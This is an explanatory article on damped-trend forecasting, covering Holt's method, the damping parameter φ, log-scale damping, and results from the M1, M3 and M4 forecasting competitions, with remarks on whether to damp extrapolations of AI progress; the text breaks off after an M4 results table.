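# Damped-trend forecasting, the forecasting competitions, and the extrapolation of AI progress

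## Trends, naive forecasts and forecasting competitions

A time series records one quantity at regular intervals, such as a firm's monthly sales or a country's yearly births. A forecaster who has only this record must decide how to treat its trend, the direction and pace at which the numbers have been moving. The forecaster can ignore the trend, continue it at full strength, or damp it. Damped-trend forecasting continues the trend but shrinks it at every step, so the forecast levels off. Much of the evidence about this choice comes from the M-competitions, which the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis and his collaborators have run since the early 1980s to compare forecasting methods on the same large collections of series.

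### One series, four forecasts

Rob Hyndman's forecasting textbook, in the section *7.2 Trend methods*, applies Holt's method to a yearly series that ran 66.36, 68.20, 68.12, 69.78 and 72.60 from 2012 to 2016. Holt's method is a standard technique that keeps running estimates of a series' level and trend. For 2016 it gives a level of 72.50 and a trend of 2.102 a year. The level is a little under the observed value because the method smooths away part of the latest jump.

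| Year | No change | Damped trend | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| 2019 | 72.6 | 76.6 | 78.8 | 79.0 |
| 2021 | 72.6 | 78.2 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| 2036 | 72.6 | 80.8 | 114.5 | 128.4 |

The straight-line figures up to 2021 come from the textbook, and the rest are calculated. The no-change forecast repeats the last observation. The straight line adds 2.102 every year. The damped forecast adds four-fifths of 2.102 in the first year and four-fifths of the previous year's gain in each later year, so it approaches 80.9 but never passes it. The four-fifths is an arbitrary choice for illustration. The exponential forecast grows by a constant 2.9 per cent a year, so its yearly gains keep increasing.

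One year ahead, the three forecasts with a trend are almost the same. The damped forecast and the straight line are about 5 apart after five years and about 34 apart after twenty. Disputes over trends are therefore mostly about long horizons (the horizon is the number of periods ahead being forecast).

Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, showed that varying the damping parameter φ can produce all four shapes. At φ = 0 the forecast is a flat line at the smoothed level, here 72.50, which is the no-change forecast only if the smoothing puts all its weight on the latest observation. Between 0 and 1 the trend is damped, at 1 it is a straight line, and above 1 it is exponential, which they considered "probably a dangerous option" for a system that forecasts without supervision.

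### Two meanings of "naive"

Forecasters use "naive" to mean the no-change forecast. *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), the report on the first M-competition, lists it as "Naive 1", which uses the last value as the forecast for every future period. "Naive 2" removes the seasonal pattern, makes the same forecast, and then puts the pattern back. Statisticians also call the no-change forecast the random-walk forecast, because if each change in a series is an independent shock that averages zero, the last value is the best forecast of the next one.

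In ordinary speech, a naive forecast is the unthinking continuation of a trend, which on a growing series is nearly the opposite of the technical meaning. Someone who calls a projection of AI progress naive usually means that it just extends the past trend. The simplest forecast of this kind comes from the drift method, which extends a line through the first and last observations. On the five values above, the average yearly change is (72.60 − 66.36) / 4 = 1.56, so the drift forecast for 2021 is 80.4, while the naive forecast in the technical sense is 72.6. The software can add to the confusion, because in the code that accompanies *3.1 Some simple forecasting methods*, another section of Hyndman's textbook, one function produces both forecasts, with a single option to turn the drift on.

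From here on, "naive" has only its technical sense, a forecast of no change, and "straight extrapolation" means continuing the trend at full strength. A finding that some method beat the naive forecast therefore doesn't show whether extending the trend was a mistake.

The naive forecast is also harder to beat than its name suggests. In *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong (2001) held that a fair evaluation has to compare a method with reasonable alternatives, and the simplest alternative is to forecast no change. The textbook chapter *8 Low-hanging fruit* cites a study by Morlidge across several businesses in which half of the forecasts did no better than the naive forecast.

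### The logarithmic scale

On an ordinary, or raw, axis, equal distances represent equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100.

Suppose that a series multiplies by the same factor g in every period. Its value after t periods is

y(t) = y(0) × gᵗ,

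and taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y(t) = log y(0) + t × log g.

The right-hand side is a fixed starting point plus a fixed amount per period, so it describes a straight line with slope log g. For example, a series that triples every year (1, 3, 9, 27, 81) has base-10 logarithms of 0, 0.48, 0.95, 1.43 and 1.91, each about 0.48 above the one before. Constant percentage growth therefore appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, rather than the increasingly steep curve it forms on an ordinary axis.

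A trend is therefore "straight" only relative to a scale. Suppose the tripling series has reached 81 and we forecast five more years. A straight line on the raw scale adds the last gain of 54 each year and reaches 351, while a straight line on the log scale triples each year and reaches 19,683. A forecaster can damp the trend on either scale. Damping the log-scale trend by a fifth each year, as in the earlier example, gives about 1,550, which is far below the undamped forecast but more than four times the straight-line forecast on the raw scale. So a damped forecast is more cautious than a straight line on the same scale, but not always more cautious than one on a different scale. In the first M-competition, Holt's method extended its line on the raw scale, adding a constant amount per period.

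### How a competition works

A close fit to past data is an unreliable guide to how well a method will forecast. A flexible enough formula can match every fluctuation in a record and still forecast badly. The textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that accuracy can only be measured on data that were not used in the fitting. Forecasting competitions apply this rule on a large scale. The organiser collects many series, removes the end of each one (the holdout), lets the participants fit their methods to the rest, and then compares their forecasts with the holdout.

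The first M-competition used 1,001 series: 302 from individual companies, 236 from industries, 319 macroeconomic and 144 demographic. The holdout was the last 6 values of each yearly series, the last 8 of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly one. Seven experts ran 24 methods, each taking those in his own field, which addressed a complaint that one person had run everything in a 1979 study. For most methods, a program read the series, chose its own settings and produced forecasts that nobody adjusted afterwards, even if they looked odd, so anyone could replicate the results. Box-Jenkins modelling, the most elaborate statistical approach of the time, took an expert more than an hour per series, so the organiser allowed it and two other methods to be run on a sample of 111.

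The scorers then averaged the errors over all the series at each horizon (one step ahead, two steps ahead, and so on). These averages combine different lengths of time, because a step is a month in some series and a year in others. Of the 1,001 series, 617 were monthly and only 181 yearly. Past the eighth step only the monthly series remain, so the errors at the longest horizon, 18 steps, are for forecasts a year and a half ahead. Only the forecasts for the yearly series reached several years ahead, and they stopped at six years.

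Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the averages. Makridakis and colleagues picked the series by quota, to cover a wide range of sources and dates, and acknowledged that the sample was not statistically random. Each series also had a single cut-off point, so an unlucky date, such as one just before a recession, could spoil every forecast for that series. The large number of series compensates for unlucky dates but does not make the sample random.

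Gardner and McKenzie tested their damped version of Holt's method on the 1,001 series after the outcomes had been public for some time. They followed the original procedure and rightly kept the last values out of the fitting, but a test on published outcomes is weaker than one on outcomes that are still hidden. This is part of the reason later competitions matter.

### Measuring the error

Averaging errors across series requires a common unit, since an error of 500 is trivial for a national income figure in millions and enormous for a small shop. Squared errors don't provide one. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, cite Chatfield's re-examination of the first competition, which found that 5 of the 1,001 series almost entirely determined the rankings by root mean squared error.

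The three error measures that recur in this literature each divide the size of the miss by another quantity. If the textbook series had been 80.00 in 2021, the straight-line forecast of 83.01 would have missed by 3.01.

| Measure | Divide the miss by | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE, mean absolute percentage error | the outcome | 3.01 / 80.00 = 3.8% |
| sMAPE, the "symmetric" version | the average of outcome and forecast | 3.01 / 81.5 = 3.7% |
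| MASE, mean absolute scaled error | the average one-step miss of the naive forecast on the earlier data | 3.01 / 1.60 = 1.9 |

The "mean" in each name means that such results are averaged over many forecasts. The 1.60 in the last row is the average size of the year-to-year changes from 2012 to 2016. MASE compares a forecast's error with that of a naive forecast one year ahead, so a forecast with a MASE of 1.9 can still be more accurate than a naive forecast at the same horizon. Over five years, the no-change forecast of 72.60 would have scored 4.6.

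The choice of error measure affects how damped forecasts score. MAPE, the main measure in the first competition, penalises forecasts that are too high more than forecasts that are too low. A forecast of ten times the outcome has an error of 900 per cent, while a forecast of a tenth of the outcome has an error of only 90 per cent. Under sMAPE, both score about 164 per cent. MAPE's asymmetry favours damping a rising trend, because damping lowers the forecast. The effect is small on ordinary business series, where errors are modest, but it could decide which method scores best on a series that multiplies several times over within the forecast horizon.

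Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed MASE because the percentage measures fail on ordinary data. If a month's sales are zero, MAPE divides by zero; if a series contains negative values, as stock returns do, sMAPE can be negative. They advised against every measure that the first and third M-competitions had used. Their objection has less force for series that stay well above zero, as most long-run growth series do.

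### The M-competitions

The early competitions were small and, according to *A Brief History of Forecasting Competitions* (Hyndman, 2019), controversial. The first competition's organiser recruited his seven participants by telephone and post. The fifth had 8,229 participants from 101 countries and $100,000 in prizes, according to *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021).

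| Competition | Results published | Series | Kinds of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 1982 | 1,001 | company, industry, macroeconomic, demographic; yearly to monthly |
| M2 | 1993 | 29 | 23 company series, 6 US macroeconomic |
| M3 | 2000 | 3,003 | as M1, plus finance and other; mostly yearly to monthly |
| M4 | 2020 | 100,000 | as M3; yearly to hourly |
| M5 | 2022 | about 42,000 | daily sales at Walmart, from single products up to regional totals |
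| M6 | 2024 | 100 | prices of 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds |

M2 and M6 ran in real time, so participants submitted their forecasts before the actual values existed. M1, M3 and M4 are the useful competitions for studying long-run trends because they include many yearly series (181, 645 and 23,000 respectively). The daily grocery sales in M5 and the share prices in M6 have little bearing on how long a growth trend will continue.

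The 2021 review cautions against assuming that results from one setting carry over to another. Competitions with mixed data identify what works on average across many domains, and the winning method need not be the best in each of them. Results from M5, which covered ten American stores, might not hold for a grocer in China. AI forecasters work with series that are even less like the competition data, such as the computing power used in training or the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete. These series often grow by a large factor each year, and forecasters commonly fit a straight line to them on a log scale and extend it for years. The usual lesson from the competitions is to damp the trend when forecasting far ahead, which raises the question of whether these lines should be damped too.

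## How the damped-trend method works

Holt's method adds a trend to an older technique, simple exponential smoothing, and the damped-trend method adds one number, φ, to Holt's method.

### Simple exponential smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of where a series stands, its level, and revises the estimate whenever a new value arrives:

new level = α × new value + (1 − α) × old level.

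The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the level is the latest value, and a lower α smooths away more noise. The level is in effect a weighted average of all past values. At α = 0.5, the latest value has a weight of 1/2, the one before it 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The forecast for every future period is the current level.

Gardner's (2006) research review, *Exponential smoothing*, traces the technique to Robert Brown, who devised it for the US Navy in 1944 to track submarines. In the 1950s the Navy adopted it for its inventories of spare parts, largely because it needed less stored data than a moving average. It requires storing only one number per item, the latest level.

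A flat forecast always lags behind a growing series. If a series rises by exactly 10 in every period and α is 0.5, the one-step forecasts settle at 20 too low. Raising α to 1 reduces the error to 10, but no value of α removes it.

### Holt's method

Charles Holt, who worked independently of Brown in the 1950s, added a running estimate of the trend. Write y for the observed value, ℓ for the level and b for the trend, with t marking the current period and t−1 the previous one. Holt's method updates both estimates each time a value arrives:

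ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β) bₜ₋₁

The new level is a weighted average of the observed value and the value predicted from the old level and trend. The new trend is a weighted average of the latest change in the level and the old trend, and the parameter β sets how quickly the trend responds. The forecast for h periods ahead is the level plus h times the trend, so the forecasts form a straight line.

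Suppose the old level is 91, the old trend is 11, and both α and β are 0.5. The forecast for the next period is 102, but the observed value is 98. The new level is halfway between them, at 100. The level has therefore risen by 9, and the new trend is halfway between 9 and 11, at 10. The next forecasts are 110, 120, 130 and so on.

This small revision has a large effect far ahead. The new value lowers the forecast for the date now twenty periods away, from 322 to 300. A miss of 4 has moved that forecast by 22 because a straight line multiplies any error in the trend by the length of the horizon.

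### The damping parameter

The first M-competition had shown that methods with a straight-line trend tended to overshoot at long horizons. One participant, Lewandowski, used a proprietary system that damped the trend in every series, and damped it more in noisy ones. It did well far ahead on many series, but it also made some extremely large errors, and on series with a strong trend its forecasts fell well below the outcomes. Gardner and McKenzie wanted a simple method that could run automatically on thousands of series and would leave a steady trend almost untouched. They took Holt's equations and multiplied the old trend by φ wherever it appears:

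ℓₜ = α yₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φ bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β) φ bₜ₋₁

forecast for h periods ahead = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) bₜ

With a level of 100, a trend of 10 and φ = 0.8, the forecast rises by 8 in the first period, 6.4 in the second and 5.12 in the third. The forecasts are therefore 108, 114.4 and 119.5. The sum in brackets is a geometric series, equal to φ(1 − φʰ)/(1 − φ). As h grows, φʰ shrinks towards zero, and the forecast approaches a ceiling:

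ceiling = ℓₜ + bₜ × φ/(1 − φ).

Here φ/(1 − φ) is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the ceiling is 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. However far ahead the forecaster looks, the forecast never adds more than four periods' worth of the current trend. Small changes in φ near 1 move this limit a long way:

| φ | Total future growth, in periods of the current trend | Periods until half of that growth has occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |
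| 0.8 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 13.5 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 34.3 |

The method reduces to simple exponential smoothing when φ = 0 and to Holt's method when φ = 1. With φ = 1.1, the example reaches 730 after twenty periods, compared with 300 for the straight line, which shows why Gardner and McKenzie warned against values above 1 in automatic systems.

Gardner and McKenzie identified the random processes for which damped-trend forecasts have the smallest possible average squared error. In one of the simplest, each change in the series equals φ times the previous change plus a random shock. If the series has just risen by 10 and φ is 0.8, the best forecast is a rise of 8 in the next period and 6.4 in the one after.

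Gardner and McKenzie later gave φ a more intuitive meaning in *Why the damped trend works* (2009). In the model they use to justify the method, the trend has a probability φ of continuing each period. If it doesn't continue, a random value that averages zero replaces it. The chance that today's trend is still running after h periods is then φʰ, and the damped forecast is an average over all the dates at which the trend might break. At φ = 0.8, the trend lasts another four periods on average, so the forecast's ceiling is four periods of growth at today's rate above the current level. On this reading, the series might continue in a straight line for some time and then stop abruptly, even though the damped forecast is a smooth curve.

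Some software versions of the method start damping at the second step rather than the first, so the first forecast adds the whole trend. With a trend of 10, such a version would give a ceiling of 150 rather than 140. Gardner explains that the two versions produce the same forecasts if the software fits the starting values and parameters by least squares, because the estimated trend then differs by a factor of φ. The trend values reported by different programs are therefore not always interchangeable.

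### φ depends on the length of the period

Interpreting φ requires knowing the length of the period. If growth is multiplied by 0.98 every month, then over a year it is multiplied by 0.98¹², or about 0.78. Damping that looks negligible in monthly data is therefore substantial in yearly terms. Half of all future growth occurs within three years if φ is 0.98 a month, but takes 34 years if φ is 0.98 a year.

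The monthly φ is the twelfth root of the yearly φ, so 0.8 a year corresponds to about 0.982 a month. Mixing up the two causes large errors. For example, if a series is at 100 and growing by 10 a year, a φ of 0.8 a year gives the forecast a ceiling of 140. If a forecaster applied 0.8 to monthly steps by mistake, the forecast could add only four months of growth, and the ceiling would be about 103.

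### Damping exponential growth

Holt's method and its damped version both measure the trend as an amount per period, such as 10 units a year. A ratio is a more natural measure for a series that grows by a percentage or a multiple. Gardner credits Pegels with a 1969 method that estimates this ratio by smoothing the ratios of successive levels. If the growth ratio is r, the undamped forecast multiplies the level by r each period, so it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

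In *Exponential smoothing with a damped multiplicative trend* (2003), Taylor added damping to this method. He accepted that more real series might have multiplicative trends than additive ones, but thought that Holt's more conservative forecasts would probably be safer for a large and varied batch of series. Since damping had improved Holt's method, he tried it on multiplicative trends too. His forecast is

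level × r^(φ + φ² + … + φʰ),

with a ceiling of level × r^(φ/(1 − φ)). The exponent is the same sum as before. Taking logarithms gives

log forecast = log level + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ) × log r,

which is an ordinary damped trend on the log scale. A forecaster can therefore get the same kind of curve by taking logarithms of the data, applying the standard damped method and converting the result back. The two procedures can produce slightly different estimates of the level and the growth ratio, because Taylor's smooths the original values and the other smooths their logarithms. From the same level, ratio and φ, the forecasts are identical.

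For rapid growth, the choice of φ makes an enormous difference. The table shows a series that has been growing fourfold a year, as a multiple of its current level:

| Years ahead | No damping | φ = 0.95 a year | φ = 0.8 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 16 | 13 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 43 | 15 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 387 | 42 |
| Ceiling | none | about 275 billion | 256 |

For a series that has been quadrupling each year, the five-year forecast at φ = 0.95 is little more than a third of the undamped one, even though damping reduces the logarithm of the growth factor by only 5% a year. At φ = 0.8, it is about a twenty-fifth. The ceilings are even further apart, and the one for φ = 0.95 is 4¹⁹ times the starting level, too high to limit the forecast in practice. Mild damping on a log scale therefore matters for growth over the next few years, even though the eventual ceiling can be irrelevant.

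The scale matters even more than φ. Suppose the same series has just risen from 0.25 to 1, and the level and trend match these two values exactly. On the raw scale the trend is 0.75 a year, so with φ = 0.8 the ceiling is 1 + 4 × 0.75 = 4, which the series would reach after one more year of fourfold growth. With the same φ on the log scale, the ceiling is 256. A recommendation to "damp the trend" is therefore incomplete without both the scale and the damping rate.

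The two scales are much harder to tell apart on ordinary business data. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, an earlier version of his review, reports almost equal average errors on the 1,428 monthly series of the third M-competition (a mean sMAPE of 14.4 per cent for Taylor's method and 14.6 per cent for the additive damped trend). A series that grows by a few per cent a year is nearly straight on both scales over the 18 months that the competition's monthly forecasts covered, so the comparison provides little evidence about series that grow to several times their original size.

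### Damped trends and S-curves

A damped trend and an S-curve are easy to confuse because both level off. Growth in an S-curve speeds up until an inflection point, then slows towards a ceiling. Growth in a damped trend is largest in the first step of the forecast and shrinks from then on. If a series is still in the accelerating part of an S-curve, damping its trend on the raw scale makes the near-term forecasts too low. A straight-line trend also makes them too low, but by less.

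This description holds only on the scale where the damping is applied. In the φ = 0.8 example, the trend shrinks from the first year on the log scale, but on an ordinary axis the yearly gains increase until the eighth year and then start to fall. Gardner makes the same point about Taylor's method, whose forecasts can curve upwards, run almost straight or curve downwards in the near term. A trend damped on the log scale follows a Gompertz curve, a standard S-curve with an inflection point at about 37 per cent of its ceiling.

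Even so, it slows much earlier than the logistic curve, which is what most people mean by an S-curve. The growth rate of a logistic depends on how close the series is to its ceiling, so it barely falls while the ceiling is far away. The growth rate of a damped trend depends only on how many steps have passed since the forecast began. The table compares two curves that start at 1, have an initial trend of about fourfold a year and share a ceiling of 256:

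| Years ahead | Logistic | Damped on the log scale, φ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 15 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 51 | 15 |
| 5 | 205 | 42 |
| 10 | 256 | 141 |

After five years the logistic has reached four-fifths of its ceiling, and the damped trend only a sixth. The belief that growth must eventually stop is therefore not enough reason to damp next year's forecast, since growth may barely slow until the series gets close to its limit.

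In a logistic forecast, the ceiling represents a limit on the quantity itself, such as the number of households that could ever buy a product, whereas the ceiling of a damped trend follows from the current level, the current trend and φ, and changes whenever those estimates change. If the series keeps quadrupling every year and its estimated growth ratio stays at 4, each new forecast will have a ceiling four times as high as the last. Next year's ceiling would be 1,024 on the original scale, so the current ceiling of 256 is not evidence that growth will stop there.

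### Estimating φ from the data

Software estimates φ together with α and β. It runs the updating equations through the historical record, excluding the holdout, with trial values of the three parameters. At each period it forecasts the next value, and it adds up the squared errors of these forecasts. It searches for the combination of parameters with the smallest total.

Suppose a series rises by exactly 10 each time and α and β are both 1, so that the level is the last value and the trend is the last change. With φ = 0.8, every forecast adds 8 to the last value and is 2 too low. Every forecast is exact when φ = 1, so the search selects that value, which means no damping. If large rises tend to precede small ones, a lower φ produces smaller errors. Gardner and McKenzie therefore expected φ to be near 1 for strong trends and lower for noisy or erratic ones.

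Real records are much less informative about φ, because it has little effect one step ahead. From a level of 100 and a trend of 10, the next forecast is 110 with φ = 1 and 109.5 with φ = 0.95. Twenty steps ahead, the forecasts are 300 and 222. Fitting relies mainly on small differences in the one-step errors to distinguish the two values, and if the observations fluctuate by 5 or so around their trend, ten observations will rarely be enough. A long record helps because a small but consistent error eventually stands out from the noise.

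The problem is worse because the other parameters can partly compensate for a poor choice of φ, and so can the starting level and trend, which must be set before the first observation. With α = 0.1, the starting level still has 35 per cent of the weight in a simple smoothed average after ten observations. In their 1985 tests, Gardner and McKenzie took the starting values from a straight line fitted by regression, whereas the original competition had estimated them by running the method backwards through the data. On the 1,001 series, this change alone cut the average percentage error of Holt's undamped forecasts 18 steps ahead from 48.3 to 24.8.

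Starting values also affect φ directly. For *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie fitted the damped method twice to the 3,003 series of the third competition. When they based the starting values on the first five observations, the fitted trend was damped in 84 per cent of the series. When they used all the observations in the fitting period, the share fell to 70 per cent. The average forecast errors were nearly the same, at 13.5 and 13.8 per cent respectively. So for many series, this seemingly minor choice determined whether the fitted trend was damped, and forecast accuracy gave little reason to prefer either option.

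Gardner warns that the search may stop at a combination of parameters that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so he suggests starting from several different points. The forecaster also has to choose which error measure to minimise. Gardner and Acar (2019), in *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, found that minimising absolute errors usually produced better forecasts than minimising squared errors, which give more weight to a few large misses. They also found that a proper search for the best parameters improved accuracy significantly under both measures.

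Because the data often leave φ uncertain, forecasters commonly limit its range. *Trend methods*, in Hyndman's textbook, usually restricts it to between 0.8 and 0.98. The trend fades after a few steps if φ is below 0.8, and the method is hard to distinguish from Holt's if φ is close to 1. Real Statistics' *Holt’s Linear Trend with Damping*, the guide to an Excel add-in, shows users how to set a minimum of 0.8. These limits are sensible defaults for routine forecasting, but they apply per period, whether the period is a month or a year. A monthly range of 0.8 to 0.98 is equivalent to a yearly range of about 0.07 to 0.78, which doesn't overlap with a yearly range of 0.8 to 0.98.

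Even at its usual upper limit of 0.98, φ substantially lowers forecasts of fast growth. Over five yearly steps, it reduces the growth of an additive trend by only about 6 per cent, but for the series that quadruples every year, the same φ on the log scale lowers the five-year forecast from 1,024 times the current level to 683 times. At the usual lower limit of 0.8, the forecast is 42 times the current level, so five-year forecasts within the usual range of φ can differ by a factor of 16. With only a handful of yearly observations, the forecaster's choice of φ or the software's default will largely determine where in that range the forecast falls.

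## What the competitions found about damped and straight trends

### The first competition: trend or no trend

The first M-competition is mainly evidence about whether forecasters should include a trend at all. It tested both Holt's method, which projects a trend, and simple exponential smoothing, which does not. Makridakis and colleagues ranked 21 methods by accuracy on the 1,001 series and averaged the ranks. Holt's method averaged 0.01 of a place worse than simple smoothing, well below the 0.23 needed for statistical significance at the 1 per cent level.

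Different kinds of series gave opposite results, which cancelled out in this average:

| Series | Average rank of Holt's method, compared with simple smoothing | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 1.04 places better | 0.27 |
| Quarterly | 0.27 better | 0.22 |
| Monthly | 0.15 worse | 0.09 |
| Macroeconomic | 0.38 better | 0.12 |
| Company | 0.12 worse | 0.12 |
| Industry | 0.13 worse | 0.14 |
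| Demographic | 0.34 worse | 0.18 |

Simple smoothing leaves out the trend, so it did worse the further ahead it forecast on yearly series, which often have a strong trend. Random fluctuations matter more in monthly and company data. Makridakis and colleagues thought some of the more sophisticated methods extrapolated too much trend, which would explain why forecasts with no trend did well against them.

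The rows of the table overlap. Two-thirds of the company series were monthly, compared with about half of the macroeconomic ones, so the result for company data is partly a result for monthly data. Ranks also don't measure the size of forecast errors, so a method loses one place whether the next method beats it narrowly or by a wide margin.

The competition's organisers also tested whether Holt's method forecast badly at long horizons because its parameters had been chosen to minimise the errors one step ahead. They refitted it separately for every horizon, which meant 18 fits for each monthly series, and found no significant difference in accuracy. If straight lines were overshooting, the forecaster had to change the shape of the forecast, because better smoothing parameters weren't enough.

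In the sample of 111 series, Lewandowski's system, which damped every trend, had an average percentage error of 13.7 on company data and 18.2 on macroeconomic data. Emanuel Parzen's method, which explicitly modelled persistent trends, had the opposite pattern, with 18.4 on company data and 11.2 on macroeconomic data. These results are some early evidence that damping helps on noisy series and hurts on steady ones. But the sample included only 33 company series and 35 macroeconomic ones, and the two systems differed in much more than their treatment of trends.

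### The 1985 re-run

The competition did not directly compare a straight trend with the same trend damped. Gardner and McKenzie made this comparison by running Holt's method on the 1,001 series with and without φ. The table gives the mean absolute percentage errors for both, and for the version of Holt's method used in the original competition.

| Steps ahead | Holt, original | Holt, new starting values | Damped trend, new starting values |
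|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 15.2 | 14.1 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 21.6 | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 23.9 | 19.9 | 16.7 |
| 18 | 48.3 | 24.8 | 21.7 |
| Overall | 22.9 | 18.1 | 16.2 |

The errors don't rise steadily with the horizon because the yearly and quarterly series drop out along the way.

Damping reduced the overall error from 18.1 to 16.2 per cent, about a tenth. It helped more at long horizons, reducing the error by about 3 percentage points at 12 and 18 steps ahead, compared with 0.4 points at one step. This is the main evidence from the first competition's data for damping a trend when forecasting far ahead.

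But the new starting values had already reduced the error of Holt's method from 22.9 to 18.1 per cent, two and a half times the improvement from damping. The original procedure often produced negative starting forecasts, which distorted the rest of the fit. Anyone who compared the damped trend with the published results for Holt's method would have credited damping with 6.7 points of improvement, when only 1.9 came from damping.

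The benefit looks smaller in the median errors, which were 8.8 per cent for both undamped versions and 8.4 for the damped one. Since the new starting values cut the mean error sharply but left the overall median unchanged, they must mostly have prevented very bad forecasts on a minority of series. Damping seems to have worked partly the same way. At four and six steps ahead, the damped version's median error was slightly higher than that of the re-run Holt's method (7.2 against 6.9, and 9.3 against 9.1).

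The sample of 111 series shows the same difference between means and medians more clearly. At 18 steps ahead, the damped trend had a lower mean error than the straight trend (29.5 against 32.5 per cent) but a higher median error (15.5 against 13.6 per cent). The mean matters to a company that forecasts thousands of products, because a few large misses can be expensive. It is much less useful to someone forecasting a single series with a steady trend.

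Damping made almost no difference to accuracy on yearly data. The sample of 111 series included 20 yearly ones, most with a strong trend, and the fitted φ was below 1 for only about a fifth of them, compared with more than 70 per cent of the quarterly and monthly series. Because the "damped" method left the trend undamped in most of the yearly series, the near-tie doesn't show that damping a strong trend is harmless. Gardner and McKenzie tested a method that estimated φ from the data, so their result doesn't directly support imposing a low φ on a series that has grown steadily.

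Simpler versions of the damped trend also beat the undamped method. Gardner and McKenzie tried two with fewer free parameters on the 111 series, and their mean errors were 16.5 and 17.0 per cent, compared with 16.1 for the full version and 18.9 for the undamped one. The damped trend had a lower mean error than Lewandowski's system up to 15 steps ahead. Parzen's method was more accurate than the damped trend beyond 12 steps, although Gardner and McKenzie doubted whether anyone should expect useful forecasts that far ahead from past values alone.

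### The third competition and the Theta method

Makridakis and Hibon described the third competition in *The M3-competition* (2000). According to the International Institute of Forecasters, 245 of its 645 yearly series were demographic and only 83 macroeconomic. A yearly series could have as few as 14 observations, according to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page.

The Theta method won with an average sMAPE of 13.01 per cent, followed by two commercial forecasting packages with 13.19 and 13.49. The damped trend's score is usually quoted as about 13.6, which is consistent with the 13.5 and 13.8 from Gardner and McKenzie's 2009 tests. This single simple method, applied to every series, therefore came within one percentage point of the best entry.

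Theta is informative about trends because it also holds them back, though in a different way. Fioruci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2015), in *The Optimised Theta Method*, set out its steps. The forecaster removes any seasonal pattern, fits a straight line a + bt through the whole record by regression, and then constructs a second series that doubles the distance of each observation from that line:

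doubled series = 2yₜ − (a + bt).

The average of the doubled series and the line is the original series. The forecaster extends the line, forecasts the doubled series by simple exponential smoothing, and averages the two forecasts. Simple smoothing produces a flat forecast and the line rises by b per period, so the average rises by b/2 per period. Theta therefore amounts to simple exponential smoothing plus half of the long-run trend.

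The regression slope for the five yearly values from Hyndman's textbook (66.36 to 72.60) is 1.41 a year, so Theta adds half of that, 0.70 a year. If the smoothing puts all its weight on the latest value, the forecast five years ahead is 76.1, compared with 83.0 for the straight line and 78.2 for the damped trend with φ = 0.8.

A Theta forecast continues indefinitely in a straight line at half the slope of the fitted trend, whereas a damped trend levels off. Theta's success therefore shows that forecasts did well with less than the full trend, but it is not evidence that growth eventually stops.

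Over the competition's horizons, the two kinds of forecast can be hard to tell apart. The next table gives the total growth in each forecast as a multiple of the estimated trend per period, assuming that every method starts from the same estimate. The last column is the simple average of the forecasts from simple smoothing, Holt's method and the damped trend.

| Steps ahead | Holt | Damped, φ = 0.8 | Theta | Average of three |
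|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 18 | 18 | 3.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 |

The last three columns agree almost exactly at six steps ahead, the longest horizon of the yearly forecasts. By 18 steps, Theta's growth is more than twice that of the damped trend. The agreement at six steps depends on choosing φ = 0.8, and in practice Theta takes its trend from the whole record while the damped method gives more weight to recent changes. Even so, good results over six years can't show whether to halve a trend permanently or reduce it gradually to zero, and the two forecasts are very different after twenty years.

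The Theta method does not have to keep exactly half of the trend. Fioruci and colleagues used the data to choose the share. They replaced the doubling with a multiple θ, so that the final forecast keeps a share 1 − 1/θ of the trend. At θ = 1 the forecast has no trend, at θ = 2 the method is the original Theta, and at θ = 5 the forecast keeps 80 per cent of the trend. Their procedure hides part of the known record, forecasts it with each candidate value, and keeps the value that did best, rather than relying on errors one step ahead. They reported better accuracy than the original method on the M3 series, which suggests that the right share varies from one series to another. However, the M3 outcomes had been public for about fifteen years by then.

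### Averages of several forecasts

Forecasters can also weaken a trend unintentionally by averaging forecasts. In the first competition, the organisers averaged the forecasts of six methods, and the result was more accurate overall than any of the six. It was also more accurate than an average that weighted the methods according to their past errors. Two of the six methods had no trend, so if the other four had all projected the same trend, the simple average would have contained two-thirds of it.

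The fourth competition made this kind of average its main benchmark. *The M4 Competition* (2020) covered 61 forecasting methods, and the benchmark was the simple average of the three forecasts in the last column of the table above. The overall sMAPEs usually quoted for it and its components are:

| Method | Overall sMAPE, M4 |
|---|---|
| Simple exponential smoothing (no trend) | 13.09% |
| Holt's method (straight trend) | 13.77% |
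| Damped trend | 12.66% |
| Average of the three | 12.55% |

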